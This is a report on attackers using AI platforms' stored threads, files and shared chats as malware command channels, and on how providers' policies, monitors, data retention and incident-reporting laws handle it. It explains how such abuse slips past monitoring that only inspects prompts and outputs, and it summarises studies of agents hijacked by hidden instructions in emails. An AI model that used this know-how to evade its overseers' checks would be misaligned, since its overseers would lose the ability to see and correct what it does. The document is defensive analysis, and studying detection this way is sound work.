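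Some of Anthropic's wording fits storage abuse less well. "Submits inputs" sounds like typing prompts, although a file or a display name is also an input in the ordinary sense. The clause on botnets covers developing tools to manage them, and someone who leaves orders in a thread isn't obviously developing a tool. Neither ambiguity would help an attacker much, because Anthropic separately bans unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced its section on computer and network compromise, which took effect that September.

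Google's AI policy leaves the most room for argument. A person who saved an encrypted order without running a model could claim not to have interacted with generative AI. The impersonation clause mentions only individuals, so a fake support department would have to count as fraud instead. Cloud customers are also bound by a general acceptable use policy, which bans phishing and the distribution of viruses on any service it covers. For developers who use the Gemini API directly, Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists the AI policy and a set of additional terms as the rules they accept, and doesn't mention the cloud policy. But the AI policy also forbids illegal activity in general, so such arguments would probably fail for them too.

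The gap therefore lies mostly in checking. These companies' rules already give them grounds to act on storage abuse, but they may never see it. A new clause about misusing threads would not deter a spy or help OpenAI find the spy's account. It might help slightly inside the company if staff build their detection tools and statistics around the policy's categories.

Even for prompts and answers, the checks that companies describe cover less than their policies do. Google says its automated systems scan the Gemini API for content such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Malware isn't among its examples, unless "dangerous content" includes it. A Google help page with almost the same title as the company's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives examples of detectable misuse. Most begin with an attempt to generate something, but one is the use of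 generated content for fraud.

### How Microsoft monitors for abuse

Of these companies, Microsoft gives the clearest public description of abuse monitoring. It divides the process into four stages, and the question at each stage is what would happen to an account that only stored messages.

The process starts with content classification, in which models examine prompts and completions (Microsoft's word for a model's answers) for the kinds of harm listed in the code of conduct and give each a severity level. That list includes active malware, so the models could in principle flag a prompt asking for help with a botnet. The real-time filter, which can block a prompt or answer, covers fewer kinds of harm. Microsoft describes models for four categories, which its *Foundry Safety* names as violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Customers can add their own categories, but an attacker won't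 add one for malware.

The next step is abuse pattern capture, in which algorithms score each customer's behaviour over time. The score depends heavily on how often and how severely the classifiers have flagged the customer's prompts and completions. Microsoft's example of deliberate misconduct is a series of jailbreak attempts, meaning attempts to make a model break its rules. A customer who never sends a prompt has no flagged content and no jailbreak attempts on record. Microsoft presents these factors as examples, so the real system may use others.

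An AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged material. Human reviewers take over when the automated review isn't confident enough or isn't available. They can read the text only on specially secured computers and with a manager's approval, and for customers' resources in the European Economic Area, they must be located there too. These precautions make sense when the text may contain a company's secrets, but they also make it unlikely that anyone will browse an unflagged account out of curiosity.

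If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. This suits a legitimate business whose chatbot has been misused by a visitor, but it would alert an espionage group to move elsewhere. As an exception, Microsoft can suspend access when abuse is severe or recurring, and command and control would presumably qualify.

The stages described so far apply to prompts and completions. Microsoft's explanation of how it handles customers' data covers files, threads and vector stores separately. Microsoft stores these in the customer's own part of Azure and encrypts them. Customers can supply their own encryption key and delete the data at any time. The explanation covers where the data is and who can use it, but does not mention any check of stored data for abuse.

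The filters can examine stored text only when the service adds it to a prompt. A backdoor like SesameOp would not need that step on Microsoft's platform either.

Microsoft's legal terms allow more monitoring than this description suggests. For AI features in preview, Microsoft "may process and store Customer Data submitted to the service" to look for abuse, unless a product's terms or documentation provide otherwise. Customer Data is broader than prompts and completions, and Microsoft's documentation labels the Assistants API as a preview, so Microsoft seems to have reserved the right to check stored threads for abuse on its own platform. It is unclear whether it ever did so.

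### What OpenAI keeps, and for how long

OpenAI publishes a table of how long it retains data from each part of its API. It still lists the Assistants API, although the company has closed it. These are the rows that matter most for storage abuse:

| Object | Abuse monitoring log | The object itself |
|---|---|---|
| File | 30 days | Until deleted, or until an expiry date set by the customer |
| Thread and its messages | 30 days | Until deleted |
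| Assistant | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Vector store | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Reusable agent | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Conversation and its items | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| ChatKit thread | Until deleted | Until deleted |

OpenAI keeps a saved model answer for 30 days by default, but the storage features can hold data far longer. A customer can return to an untouched thread years later, provided the feature still exists. This is useful to businesses with long-running customer records, but also to an intruder who wants a backdoor to stay dormant for six months.

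OpenAI removes threads, assistants and vector stores from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them. If the same rule applied in 2025, OpenAI would still have held about a month of the commands that SesameOp deleted after collecting them. OpenAI couldn't have read these commands, but it could have counted them and seen when each one arrived.

The monitoring log should also help, since it covers all use of the API. But OpenAI's examples of its contents all come from running a model, so it is unclear how much the log contains when no model runs. An entry for a saved message might include the text, or only the time and the account.

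Thirty days is also short for an espionage case. The intruders in the SesameOp investigation had been in the victim's network for several months, so a log of only the last month could have missed the beginning of the channel. OpenAI can keep logs longer when it reasonably needs to protect its services or other people, but to do so for a particular account, it has to become suspicious before the old entries are deleted.

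The entries for conversations and ChatKit threads are unclear. "Until deleted" in the log column may mean only that the record of a conversation can be kept beyond the general 30-day limit for logs, which OpenAI gives on the same page. Taken literally, it would mean that the monitoring record lasts only until the customer deletes the conversation. Malware that deleted its conversation would then also erase the evidence, which it couldn't do with the old threads. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, but an explanation would be useful because conversations have replaced threads.

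OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when API customers submit them as input to certain endpoints, all of which call a model. If the scan flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even for customers with its strictest privacy terms. The company doesn't describe a similar check for malware in files that customers upload but never use with a model.

These documents don't establish what the companies do internally. Attackers read documentation, so a provider has good reason not to publish its methods in full. OpenAI may already count assistants that never run, or look for stored text that resembles encrypted data. Outsiders can't easily test for this, because OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher who stored a suspicious but harmless file to see whether anyone noticed might lose the account and still not know what had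 triggered the ban. Anthropic permits security research within an authorised programme, though a test of its monitoring might not qualify.

### Why stored objects seem to get less attention

The best-supported explanation for the difference is that the companies tied their checks to inference. Microsoft filters text while it processes a prompt. Anthropic describes its real-time safeguards as blocking or limiting outputs. Google's cloud division varies its monitoring depending on which model a customer uses.

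For most of its own models, Google Cloud runs automated classifiers and may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if the classifiers detect something suspicious. For the models it calls "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work, it may also break logged text into anonymised fragments and analyse patterns of use.

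Matching the level of monitoring to a model's power is a sensible way to deal with the risk that the model will help somebody do something terrible. But a saved note has no model attached, so there is no obvious level of monitoring to apply. The main exceptions are OpenAI's checks on shared chats and custom GPTs, which it runs because a user publishes something.

Encryption only partly explains why providers' safety checks miss abuse. Microsoft encrypts everything its customers store, but the platform can still process the data, since it has to decrypt a thread to show it to the customer. When a customer supplies the key, a provider may still arrange separate access for monitoring. Google, for instance, doesn't use customers' own keys to encrypt its abuse logs.

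Encryption would have made a content check difficult in the SesameOp case, because the provider never has the attacker's key. But it didn't hide the names of the vector stores or the status flags, and the ClickFix lures were in plain text. Encryption therefore doesn't explain why the companies describe so few checks on stored material.

Some of this abuse may also go unaddressed because no team takes responsibility for it. Anthropic's Safeguards Team enforces the usage policy, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the work of a Threat Intelligence team. At Google, a Trust and Safety team looks for misuse of the Gemini API. The different names are weak evidence of a gap, since one team may be part of another or work closely with it. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic initially rejected Johann Rehberger's report on the grounds that it concerned model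 safety, though Anthropic attributed the rejection to a process error.

The companies' threat reports also seem to focus on misuse of the models themselves. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) describes OpenAI's work as disrupting "malicious use of our models", and Anthropic's report covers operations in which attackers tried to use Claude. An investigator with this focus might not look for accounts that don't use the model. But these teams investigate people and networks as well as individual prompts, so they may be the staff best placed to notice storage abuse if asked to look for it.

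Privacy promises limit monitoring. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of having their prompts stored for human review, and warns that "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate" as a result. Google exempts cloud customers with negotiated contracts from human review by default. A company that has sold its service on such terms can't start reading every customer's files without violating them.

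But privacy doesn't explain why stored objects get less attention than prompts. A prompt can contain a medical history or a draft merger agreement, and the companies run classifiers on prompts anyway. Zero data retention doesn't cover OpenAI's main storage features. The privacy promises also mostly concern content. OpenAI separates customer content from what it calls system data, which includes account details and usage statistics, and it uses system data to run its services. Counting the assistants an account creates but never runs would seem to fall within this use of system data. Privacy would be a stronger explanation if a company had proposed a check on stored data and dropped it because customers objected, but none of these documents describes such a decision.

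### Whether a company would have to report it

Outsiders can't see into private storage, so legally required reports of abuse would be valuable evidence. The main new laws on advanced AI require incident reports, but they define incidents by what a model does.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. These are the safety frameworks in which companies set out, for example, when a new model would be too dangerous to release. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, must also have done one of the following in that incident:

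- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A company could therefore write a framework that meets the law's definition without mentioning stored threads or shared links. Its ordinary security policies may cover them, but the law doesn't require the company to treat them as part of this risk.

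Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) in a way that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SesameOp was none of these. Nobody tampered with or stole a model's weights, and the model presumably specified in the attacker's assistants never ran.

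The size of the harm wouldn't change this. Suppose criminals used stored threads to direct an attack on hospital computers and 60 patients died. The deaths would pass the threshold, but the AI company would have no critical safety incident to report because the frontier model would have done nothing. California's law also excludes harm involving a model and other software if the model "did not materially contribute". Its definition of catastrophic risk does mention "storage", but only the developer's storage of the model itself.

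Of the cases described earlier, CLOSEDQUORUM comes closer to being reportable, because models choose its actions without a human operator. It might qualify if one of those models met the law's definition and the thefts from a single incident passed $1 billion. "Plus 5.6" also used a model, but only to repeat a notice, and its known harm was far too small to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four kinds of incident and the same exclusion as California's law. A developer must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in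 California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An earlier New York State Senate text would have covered some events that only provided evidence of increased risk. The first kind it listed was a frontier model acting autonomously, so that version doesn't seem to cover storage abuse much better.

The European Union's AI Act is a little broader and doesn't require 50 victims. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, from the law firm Freshfields, notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on incidents applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must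 separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

A voluntary code of practice gives those companies one way to meet the duty. Under the code, a company must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and describe the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the model's involvement, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

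A company filling in that form for SesameOp would have nothing to enter under the model's involvement. This suggests that the code's drafters did not have such cases in mind, though it doesn't prove that they excluded them. If storage abuse helped to shut down a power station, a regulator could cite the word "indirectly", but would still have to argue that a saved thread was part of an AI system and that the attack was an incident of that system rather than of the power station's computers. For an espionage case with no known physical damage, the company could reasonably decide not to report.

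Even if the code's definition isn't useful here, some of its other requirements would be, such as that companies follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report problems. Microsoft found SesameOp from the victim's side, so a good way for outsiders to report problems may matter more than another classifier. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission wants companies to record relevant information continuously, because it is often lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident, as could easily happen with a 30-day log.

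It seems reasonable for laws about catastrophic risk to leave out most of this abuse. A malicious shared chat poses much the same problem however capable the chatbot behind it is, and a state office that received a report on every such page would soon stop reading them. But the omission limits what the public can learn from the anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents that California will begin publishing in 2027 and New York in 2028. If storage abuse doesn't appear in those summaries, readers won't be able to infer how common it is.

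The EU's Digital Services Act may be a better fit for published pages, because it concerns content that companies host. OpenAI already reports under that law on its checks of shared chats and custom GPTs, and could add figures for the malicious pages it removes. What the public learns about private threads still depends on what companies choose to include in their threat reports.

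## Detecting abuse from account activity, and designing features that are harder to abuse

A provider can often tell that an account is behaving strangely without reading its stored content. An activity signal is evidence of abuse drawn from what an account does, such as how many objects it creates, how often its programs connect, and from which networks. Encrypting messages doesn't hide this activity, so activity signals suit private storage, where content checks can examine the least. But many honest customers also behave strangely, and on a large platform they greatly outnumber the attackers.

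### Four signals and their innocent explanations

The most obvious warning sign is an account that keeps creating stored objects but never runs a model, as SesameOp's did. A provider can detect this by counting the objects created and the model runs. But legitimate accounts can show the same pattern. A company may upload its manuals months before it launches a help-desk bot, and a developer moving thousands of old threads into OpenAI's newer conversation feature would have shown it for an afternoon. An attacker could also avoid detection by occasionally asking the model a trivial question. A more robust check would therefore look at whether a model ever used the stored objects, regardless of the account's other model use.

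Another signal is a repeated cycle in which one program creates an object, a second program reads it and one of them deletes it. Two parties using storage as a mailbox produce this pattern, but so does a software team whose automated tests create, check and delete a dummy object after every code change. A clinic that deletes each patient's conversation as soon as it ends would look similar, and a provider would find it hard to justify treating good privacy practice as suspicious.

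The provider can also check where requests come from. If infected computers in several organisations share one access key, the provider sees that key used from, for example, a hospital, a telephone company and a rented server. The same pattern would appear if an app maker built a key into an app, if staff travelled, or if a business rented computers in several countries. A stolen key may also look similar, because both the thief and the rightful owner are using it. This check could also miss an attack on a single organisation, because all of its computers may reach the internet through one shared address.

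People who resell or share AI access also make this signal harder to interpret. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbot access into an API for other programs. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to a model, of which 304 (19.1 per cent) could select or rotate accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 48 restrict account sharing. A key or login that turns up in many places may therefore belong to a freeloader breaking the service's rules rather than a spy. An operator who spreads requests over many accounts can also keep each account looking ordinary.

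For published pages, the useful signal is a sudden flow of visitors from ads to a page that nobody had opened before. The provider can see this from the ad labels in the requested addresses, without inspecting the page. But some small businesses will have honest reasons to advertise a page they built with a chatbot, such as a price calculator. If the provider removed advertised pages automatically, it would take these down too, and a business could get a competitor's page removed by buying a few ads for it.

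An account's age and past behaviour can add to all of these. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) argues for using this evidence on social networks, where the operator of a fake account can choose any name but can't change the platform's record of when the account opened or what it has posted. Attackers can defeat this by letting accounts age or by stealing established ones. The clue to a stolen account is a change from its earlier behaviour, which would also be the sign to look for with malware like NIK C2, which can use its victims' OpenAI keys.

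### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 20 of them use its storage for command and control. The provider has a signal that detects 90 per cent of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag 18 of the 20 abusive accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than two in a hundred flagged accounts are abusive, because legitimate accounts outnumber abusive ones by about 50,000 to one.

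Suppose the provider then checks the flagged accounts with a second signal, which also detects 90 per cent of abusers but has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On its own, this signal would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, too many to review. Applied after the first signal, it leaves about 16 abusers and 10 innocent accounts, which two or three investigators could review in a week.

| Invented example | Abusive accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are abusive |
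|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Both signals, independent | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Both signals, overlapping | 16 | 500 | 3% |

The good result depends on the signals being independent, meaning that an innocent account that triggers the first is no more likely than any other innocent account to trigger the second. This assumption can easily be wrong. For example, the software team's automated tests create and delete objects all day and may never run a model, so this harmless activity can trigger both signals. The last row of the table assumes that half of the innocent accounts flagged by the first signal also trigger the second. The provider would then have over 500 accounts to investigate, so adding the second signal would have helped very little.

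Overlap among the abusers matters much less. If the attackers who evade one signal also evade the other, the second check misses fewer of the 18, and the final count could be slightly above 16. But those who escape would be the most careful attackers, and possibly the most dangerous.

Providers can measure how much two signals overlap. Since nearly every account is innocent, a provider can count the accounts that trigger both and compare that count with the number expected if the signals were independent. Signals that measure different things would probably work best, such as storage without inference and a key used from unrelated networks. But a company that runs its tests on rented computers around the world would still trigger both.

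*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved AI agents on office computers, reaches a similar conclusion about combining evidence. A program that contacts a model service may only be a chat window, and one that starts other programs may be an ordinary developer's tool. Neither sign is enough alone, but together they distinguish agents from most other software. Malware that only fetches stored notes would show both signs, since it contacts an AI service and then runs commands, so it may be easier to detect on the victim's computer than from the provider's side.

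### Results from a system in use

*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant figures from a working system. The researchers work for CrowdStrike, a security company, and their system looks for people who abuse CrowdStrike's own platform. For example, an intruder with a customer's stolen login might switch off the alerts that would reveal the break-in.

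The system starts with actions that could be abusive, such as dismissing an alert or creating a new user. It adds information about the person's browser, network and employer, and about any open security investigation. Someone who has always used Chrome gets an unusual score the first time they use Firefox. An anomaly detector then repeatedly splits the data at random, and treats an event as unusual if only a few splits separate it from all the others.

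Unusual activity isn't always malicious. Drew and colleagues give the example of a corporate VPN (a service that routes a user's traffic through another network) that is rare but harmless. They therefore add a second stage based on particular facts, which the company's investigators have ranked from good to extremely bad. A link to a known attacker counts for far more than the creation of a new user. An investigator then receives the highest-scoring events, along with the reasons for their scores.

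The system would have caught 11 of 28 past cases of abuse (39 per cent), while the company's older rules caught one. It also produced 30 per cent fewer alerts. Because the sample is small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 58 per cent. The researchers also tuned the system on the same cases they used to test it, which probably inflates the result, and some of the cases were exercises by CrowdStrike's own staff.

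A five-month live trial is more convincing. Investigators found 23 real cases in 173 of the new system's alerts (13.3 per cent), compared with 71 in 1,925 alerts from the older rules (3.7 per cent). The older rules' most serious alerts had missed 19 of the new system's 23 cases. The higher hit rate is a substantial improvement, but about seven in eight of the new system's reviewed alerts were still false. The older rules found more cases in total because investigators reviewed eleven times as many of their alerts.

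The 90 per cent detection rates in the invented example look optimistic compared with CrowdStrike's results. An AI company would also have fewer examples to learn from, since CrowdStrike had a few dozen and the public record contains one case like SesameOp. But storing messages without ever using a model may be a clearer sign of abuse than any available to CrowdStrike, because the attackers it looks for perform the same actions as ordinary administrators.

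### What AI misuse research measures

No published experiment from 2026 seems to have tested activity signals on the stored objects of an AI platform. Researchers who study the misuse of AI mostly work on prompts and outputs. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) proposes filters for prompts and outputs, and limits on code generation and the tools a model can use. It also proposes an alarm for unusual access times or volumes, which would work without reading content. Its subject is malware that exploits a model already installed on the victim's computer, so a provider's threads and vector stores aren't involved.

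*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also relies on the requests in its example of detecting misuse, though it sounds broader. It suggests watching for reworded versions of refused requests and for sudden changes in what a user seems to want.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier trained to detect harmful text from a model's internal activity as the model processes it. When both were set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions, the classifier detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, and a language model that read the text detected 72.7 per cent. In one test, running the classifier on an extra processor slowed the service by only 0.6 per cent. The method can't detect abuse that involves no inference, because there is no internal activity to monitor.

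*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a study of AI agents, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. Some of the agents had received hidden instructions from an outside source such as an email. On these attacks, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This supports looking at actions, but the monitors were given the actions in a transcript, and an account that only saves notes doesn't produce one.

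Pramod and colleagues also acknowledge that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark. They compare monitors at a false-alarm rate of up to 10 per cent. This is reasonable for ranking monitors, but a 10 per cent rate would flag 100,000 of every million honest accounts.

### Google's experience with Calendar and Sheets

Ordinary cloud services have dealt with this kind of abuse for longer than AI platforms have. Google has published accounts of two espionage campaigns that used its office products to pass messages, and in both cases the first clue came from outside those products.

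In October 2024 Google's threat researchers found a hacked government website hosting malware aimed at other government bodies. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers used Google Calendar to aid attacks on government entities* covers Google's May 2025 report on the malware. The malware checked a Google calendar for events on particular past dates, decrypted the commands it found in them, and wrote its encrypted results into another event. Google attributed the malware with high confidence to APT41, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

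Google developed "custom fingerprints" to find the attackers' calendars, then took those calendars down and closed the group's projects on Google Workspace, its suite of office tools. It also notified the affected organisations and gave them samples of the malware's network traffic, as SecurityWeek reported. A fingerprint here is presumably a pattern that the calendars shared, but Google hasn't said whether the pattern concerned the text, the odd dates or the way the malware used the calendar. Google built the fingerprints after finding the malware, and they might not match a program that used calendars differently.

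The same group had used Google Sheets and Google Drive to control malware in 2023, according to iHLS's *Chinese Hackers Exploit Google Calendar in Unprecedented Cyber Espionage Campaign*. IMDA's *APT41 Recent Activities*, an advisory from a Singapore government agency, reports that the group had also been distributing malware through free web-hosting services since August 2024. Losing one service seems to be a routine setback for such a group.

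The Sheets case was larger. Google confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries, including many telephone companies and government bodies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes the backdoor used, GRIDTIDE, which read its commands from a spreadsheet. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, discovered it after a security product flagged a suspicious program on a customer's server. Google linked the backdoor to a suspected Chinese group it had tracked since 2017.

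GRIDTIDE used its spreadsheet in a distinctive pattern. It began by clearing a large block of cells and recording details of the infected computer. It then checked one cell for commands every second. After 120 checks without a command, it slowed to one check every five to ten minutes, or 144 to 288 a day. After carrying out a command, it overwrote the cell with a status report. Google could have seen this pattern without reading the cells' contents, although an office dashboard that refreshes from a spreadsheet also checks the same cells all day.

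Google closed the attackers' cloud projects and accounts, cut off their access to Sheets, and worked with partners to disable the group's other infrastructure. It notified the victims and published technical details to help other organisations look for the group. Google thought an operation of this size would be hard to rebuild but expected the group to try, and noted that the group could easily switch the malware to another company's spreadsheets. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* describes a similar move by BlueDelta, a Russian state group that shifted to Ngrok, another legitimate service, after efforts to take down its infrastructure.

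These cases, like SesameOp, came to light through victims' computers and a compromised website. Providers' monitoring of storage may rarely catch spies, even at a company with Google's resources. It could also be that the cases providers catch themselves are rarely published, since a provider can close a suspicious account quietly, without learning who was behind it or having much to report. The cases do show that a provider can act quickly and widely once someone gives it a sample of the malware.

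### Discord's expiring links

Discord, a chat service, tried to reduce abuse by changing its file-sharing feature. For years, anyone with the link to a file that a user had uploaded could download it from Discord's servers, and criminals used this free hosting to distribute malware. Sophos' *Malware increasingly targets Discord for abuse* reports that, in one period the company studied, Discord was the source of 4 per cent of malware downloads over encrypted connections. In late 2023 the security company Trellix counted about 10,000 malware samples on Discord's file servers, according to gHacks' *Discord makes file links temporary to fight abuse*.

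Discord responded by making file links expire. TechRadar's *Discord is switching to temporary links to stop malware* explains that links used outside Discord would stop working after a day, while Discord would automatically renew those inside the app. The company said the change would help its safety team "restrict access to flagged content" and reduce the amount of malware. Discord's developer documentation still describes expiring links for attachments.

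Some people who had nothing to do with malware also lost out. *Trackmania* is a racing game in which players build their own tracks, and many had used Discord to host the images on their road signs. *A lot of Trackmania maps will be broken in a few months* (2023) warned that these signs would revert to the game's defaults, leaving some tracks without directions drivers needed. Donut Team, which runs a forum for people who modify games, asked its members to find their Discord images and move them by hand.

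Nobody seems to have published comparable malware counts from before and after the change, so it is hard to say how much it stopped. It didn't stop all of it, since ThreatDown's *New phishing campaign uses Discord for payload delivery* describes a June 2024 attack that still fetched a malicious program from Discord's file servers. One day may be long enough for an attack that begins with an email to use a link before it expires. SC Media's *Discord seeks to combat malware with temporary file links* quotes Discord's developers as saying that an app can get a fresh link through the API. Malware with working credentials could presumably do the same, so expiry is more effective against an abandoned download link than against an active command channel.

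Expiry also caused trouble with Discord's community invitations, which last seven days by default. Check Point Research's *From Trust to Threat* (2025) found that criminals could claim some of the expired codes for communities of their own. People who clicked on an old invitation, perhaps on a club's official website, arrived at a fake community that led them into a ClickFix attack. The attackers hosted part of the malware on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and switched to new accounts there and later to Codeberg, a rival site, during the campaign. Permanent invitations were safer, although most people would expect the opposite.

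### Changes an AI platform could make

An AI platform could copy Discord by making shared chats and pages expire after a set time unless the owner renewed them. This would clear away forgotten lures, but a one-week limit would hardly have affected the attackers in Trend Micro's study because they replaced their chats so often. It would also inconvenience teachers, forum users and anyone who had cited a chat in an article. Zendesk (2025), which makes customer-service software, offers a milder version that lets its business customers have public attachments become private after a period, though people can still open them by signing in. The Discord invitations show that, whatever the period, a provider should never give an old address to a new owner.

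Expiry would do little against command and control through private storage, because active malware keeps using its objects. It could remove a channel that an intruder had left dormant for months, but it might also delete an honest customer's records. A provider could reduce that risk by sending a warning first and keeping a recoverable copy for a while.

**Limits on unused objects.** A provider could cap the number of threads, assistants or vector stores that an account may create before a model uses any of them. An attacker with a few infected computers could stay under any reasonable cap, but one with thousands would have to open more accounts or start running the model, which would produce text for the input–output classifiers to check. The cap would inconvenience customers who load a lot of data before launch or move it from an older system. Letting them lift it by answering a short question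 about their plans would keep the inconvenience small, although an attacker could answer the question too.

**Reserved names.** Platforms could stop ordinary users from publishing under names such as "Apple Support". Apple's staff would then need a way to prove who they are, and reserving the names of AI products would cause problems for people whose first name is Claude. A list would also miss less famous names. Trend Micro found that some of the malicious chats used the name "Corda Team", which few people would think to reserve. It may be better to leave the account's display name off public pages unless the provider has verified it. This would deal with all false names except those that attackers write into the chat itself, and most people who share a chat would lose very little.

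**Warnings on public pages** are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is poor. Anthropic's notice on artifacts did not stop the fake Claude download page from working, and Trend Micro reports that the malicious shared chats carried a disclaimer too. People soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every page. One that appeared only when a visitor tried to copy a command or followed a link to a download would come at a more useful moment. Programmers would see it often and find it irritating, and many would learn to click past it, but they are probably not the people who most need it.

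**Identity checks for publishers.** A provider could ask for a phone number, a payment card or an official document, rather than only an email address, before letting anyone publish. This would slow attackers who replace their pages every few days, but it would exclude some people without documents and discourage those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident publishing a guide for others. The provider would also have to protect the identity records it collected. Criminals can get around such checks with stolen accounts, as they seem to have done with those of Google's advertisers. A more proportionate rule would apply the check only to pages that attract a large audience or paid traffic.

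Trend Micro suggests placing some of this burden on advertisers, by having Google verify them more strictly when their ads lead to shared conversations on AI platforms. This would affect very few honest people. Trend Micro also advises GitLab, which hosted the campaign's earlier pages, to vet or limit sites that look like phishing, so that the attackers couldn't go back there.

**Checking shared chats that people reach through ads.** Trend Micro proposes that Anthropic look for shared conversations that contain commands, download instructions or other signs of ClickFix, and that also receive visitors from paid ads. This looks like the best of these ideas for detecting published lures. Many harmless chats contain commands, but few are advertised, so checking for both should produce far fewer false alarms than checking for commands alone. The provider would have to read the page, but the owner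 has already made it public.

The check would need to run early, because the campaign's chats each drew so few recorded visits that a check which waited for a hundred would almost never run. The provider could pause a page at the first click from an ad and review it then. A software company that had paid to promote a genuine tutorial might lose a few hours of visitors, but this would affect few customers. The provider could also use the ad labels to connect pages. In the final wave, Trend Micro saw 33 new ad campaign codes, about half the number of chats, so a code attached to one malicious chat might well have led to another.

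The proposal has gaps. Its wording about download instructions would cover the fake outage notices and the fake Claude download page if the provider applied it to every kind of published page. But "Plus 5.6" showed its notice only after a visitor had typed something. Attackers could also point their ads to a page on another site and link to the chat from there, though the ad itself would then no longer show the trusted address.

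## Privacy limits on monitoring stored data

When a provider reads a page advertised on Google, it sees only what the owner wanted strangers to see. Monitoring private storage is harder to justify, because customers keep medical notes, contracts and unreleased code in threads and files, and most of them would object to an AI company searching all of it for a few spies. But some kinds of monitoring intrude much less than others, and the least intrusive kind is also the one most likely to have exposed SesameOp.

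### Four kinds of monitoring

| Kind of monitoring | What the provider learns about an honest customer | Does the customer's own encryption defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity signals | When, how often and from where the account's programs connect | No |
| Matching against known illegal files | Nothing, unless a file matches | Yes |
| Automated content scanning | Whatever the software flags, rightly or wrongly | Yes, though the software may notice that the text is encrypted |
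| Human reading | Everything in the text that the reviewer opens | Yes |

The last column assumes that the customer encrypts the data before uploading it, as SesameOp's operator did. Encryption that the platform applies is much less of an obstacle, probably even when the customer controls the master key. With OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, for example, a master key in the customer's own cloud account encrypts the key that protects the data, but OpenAI's systems presumably still have to decrypt the data whenever the customer uses it.

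A provider that matches files' digital fingerprints against a list of illegal files learns nothing about files that aren't on the list. Matching is therefore arguably less intrusive than using activity signals, which reveal a little about everybody. But the software has to open every file, and customers have to trust whoever decides what goes on the list.

A content classifier can recognise material that nobody has seen before, so it also makes more mistakes. A classifier that looks for malware would probably flag the case notes of a company that cleans up after computer break-ins. Most of the harm to privacy comes after the flag, when the provider keeps a copy of the flagged material or shows it to an employee.

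Human reading is the most intrusive because a reviewer sees the whole text, including parts unrelated to the suspicion. Providers try to limit this. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers who can open a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. These rules would protect an honest customer reasonably well, but a reviewer who opened one of SesameOp's orders under them would have seen unintelligible text.

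### What activity can reveal

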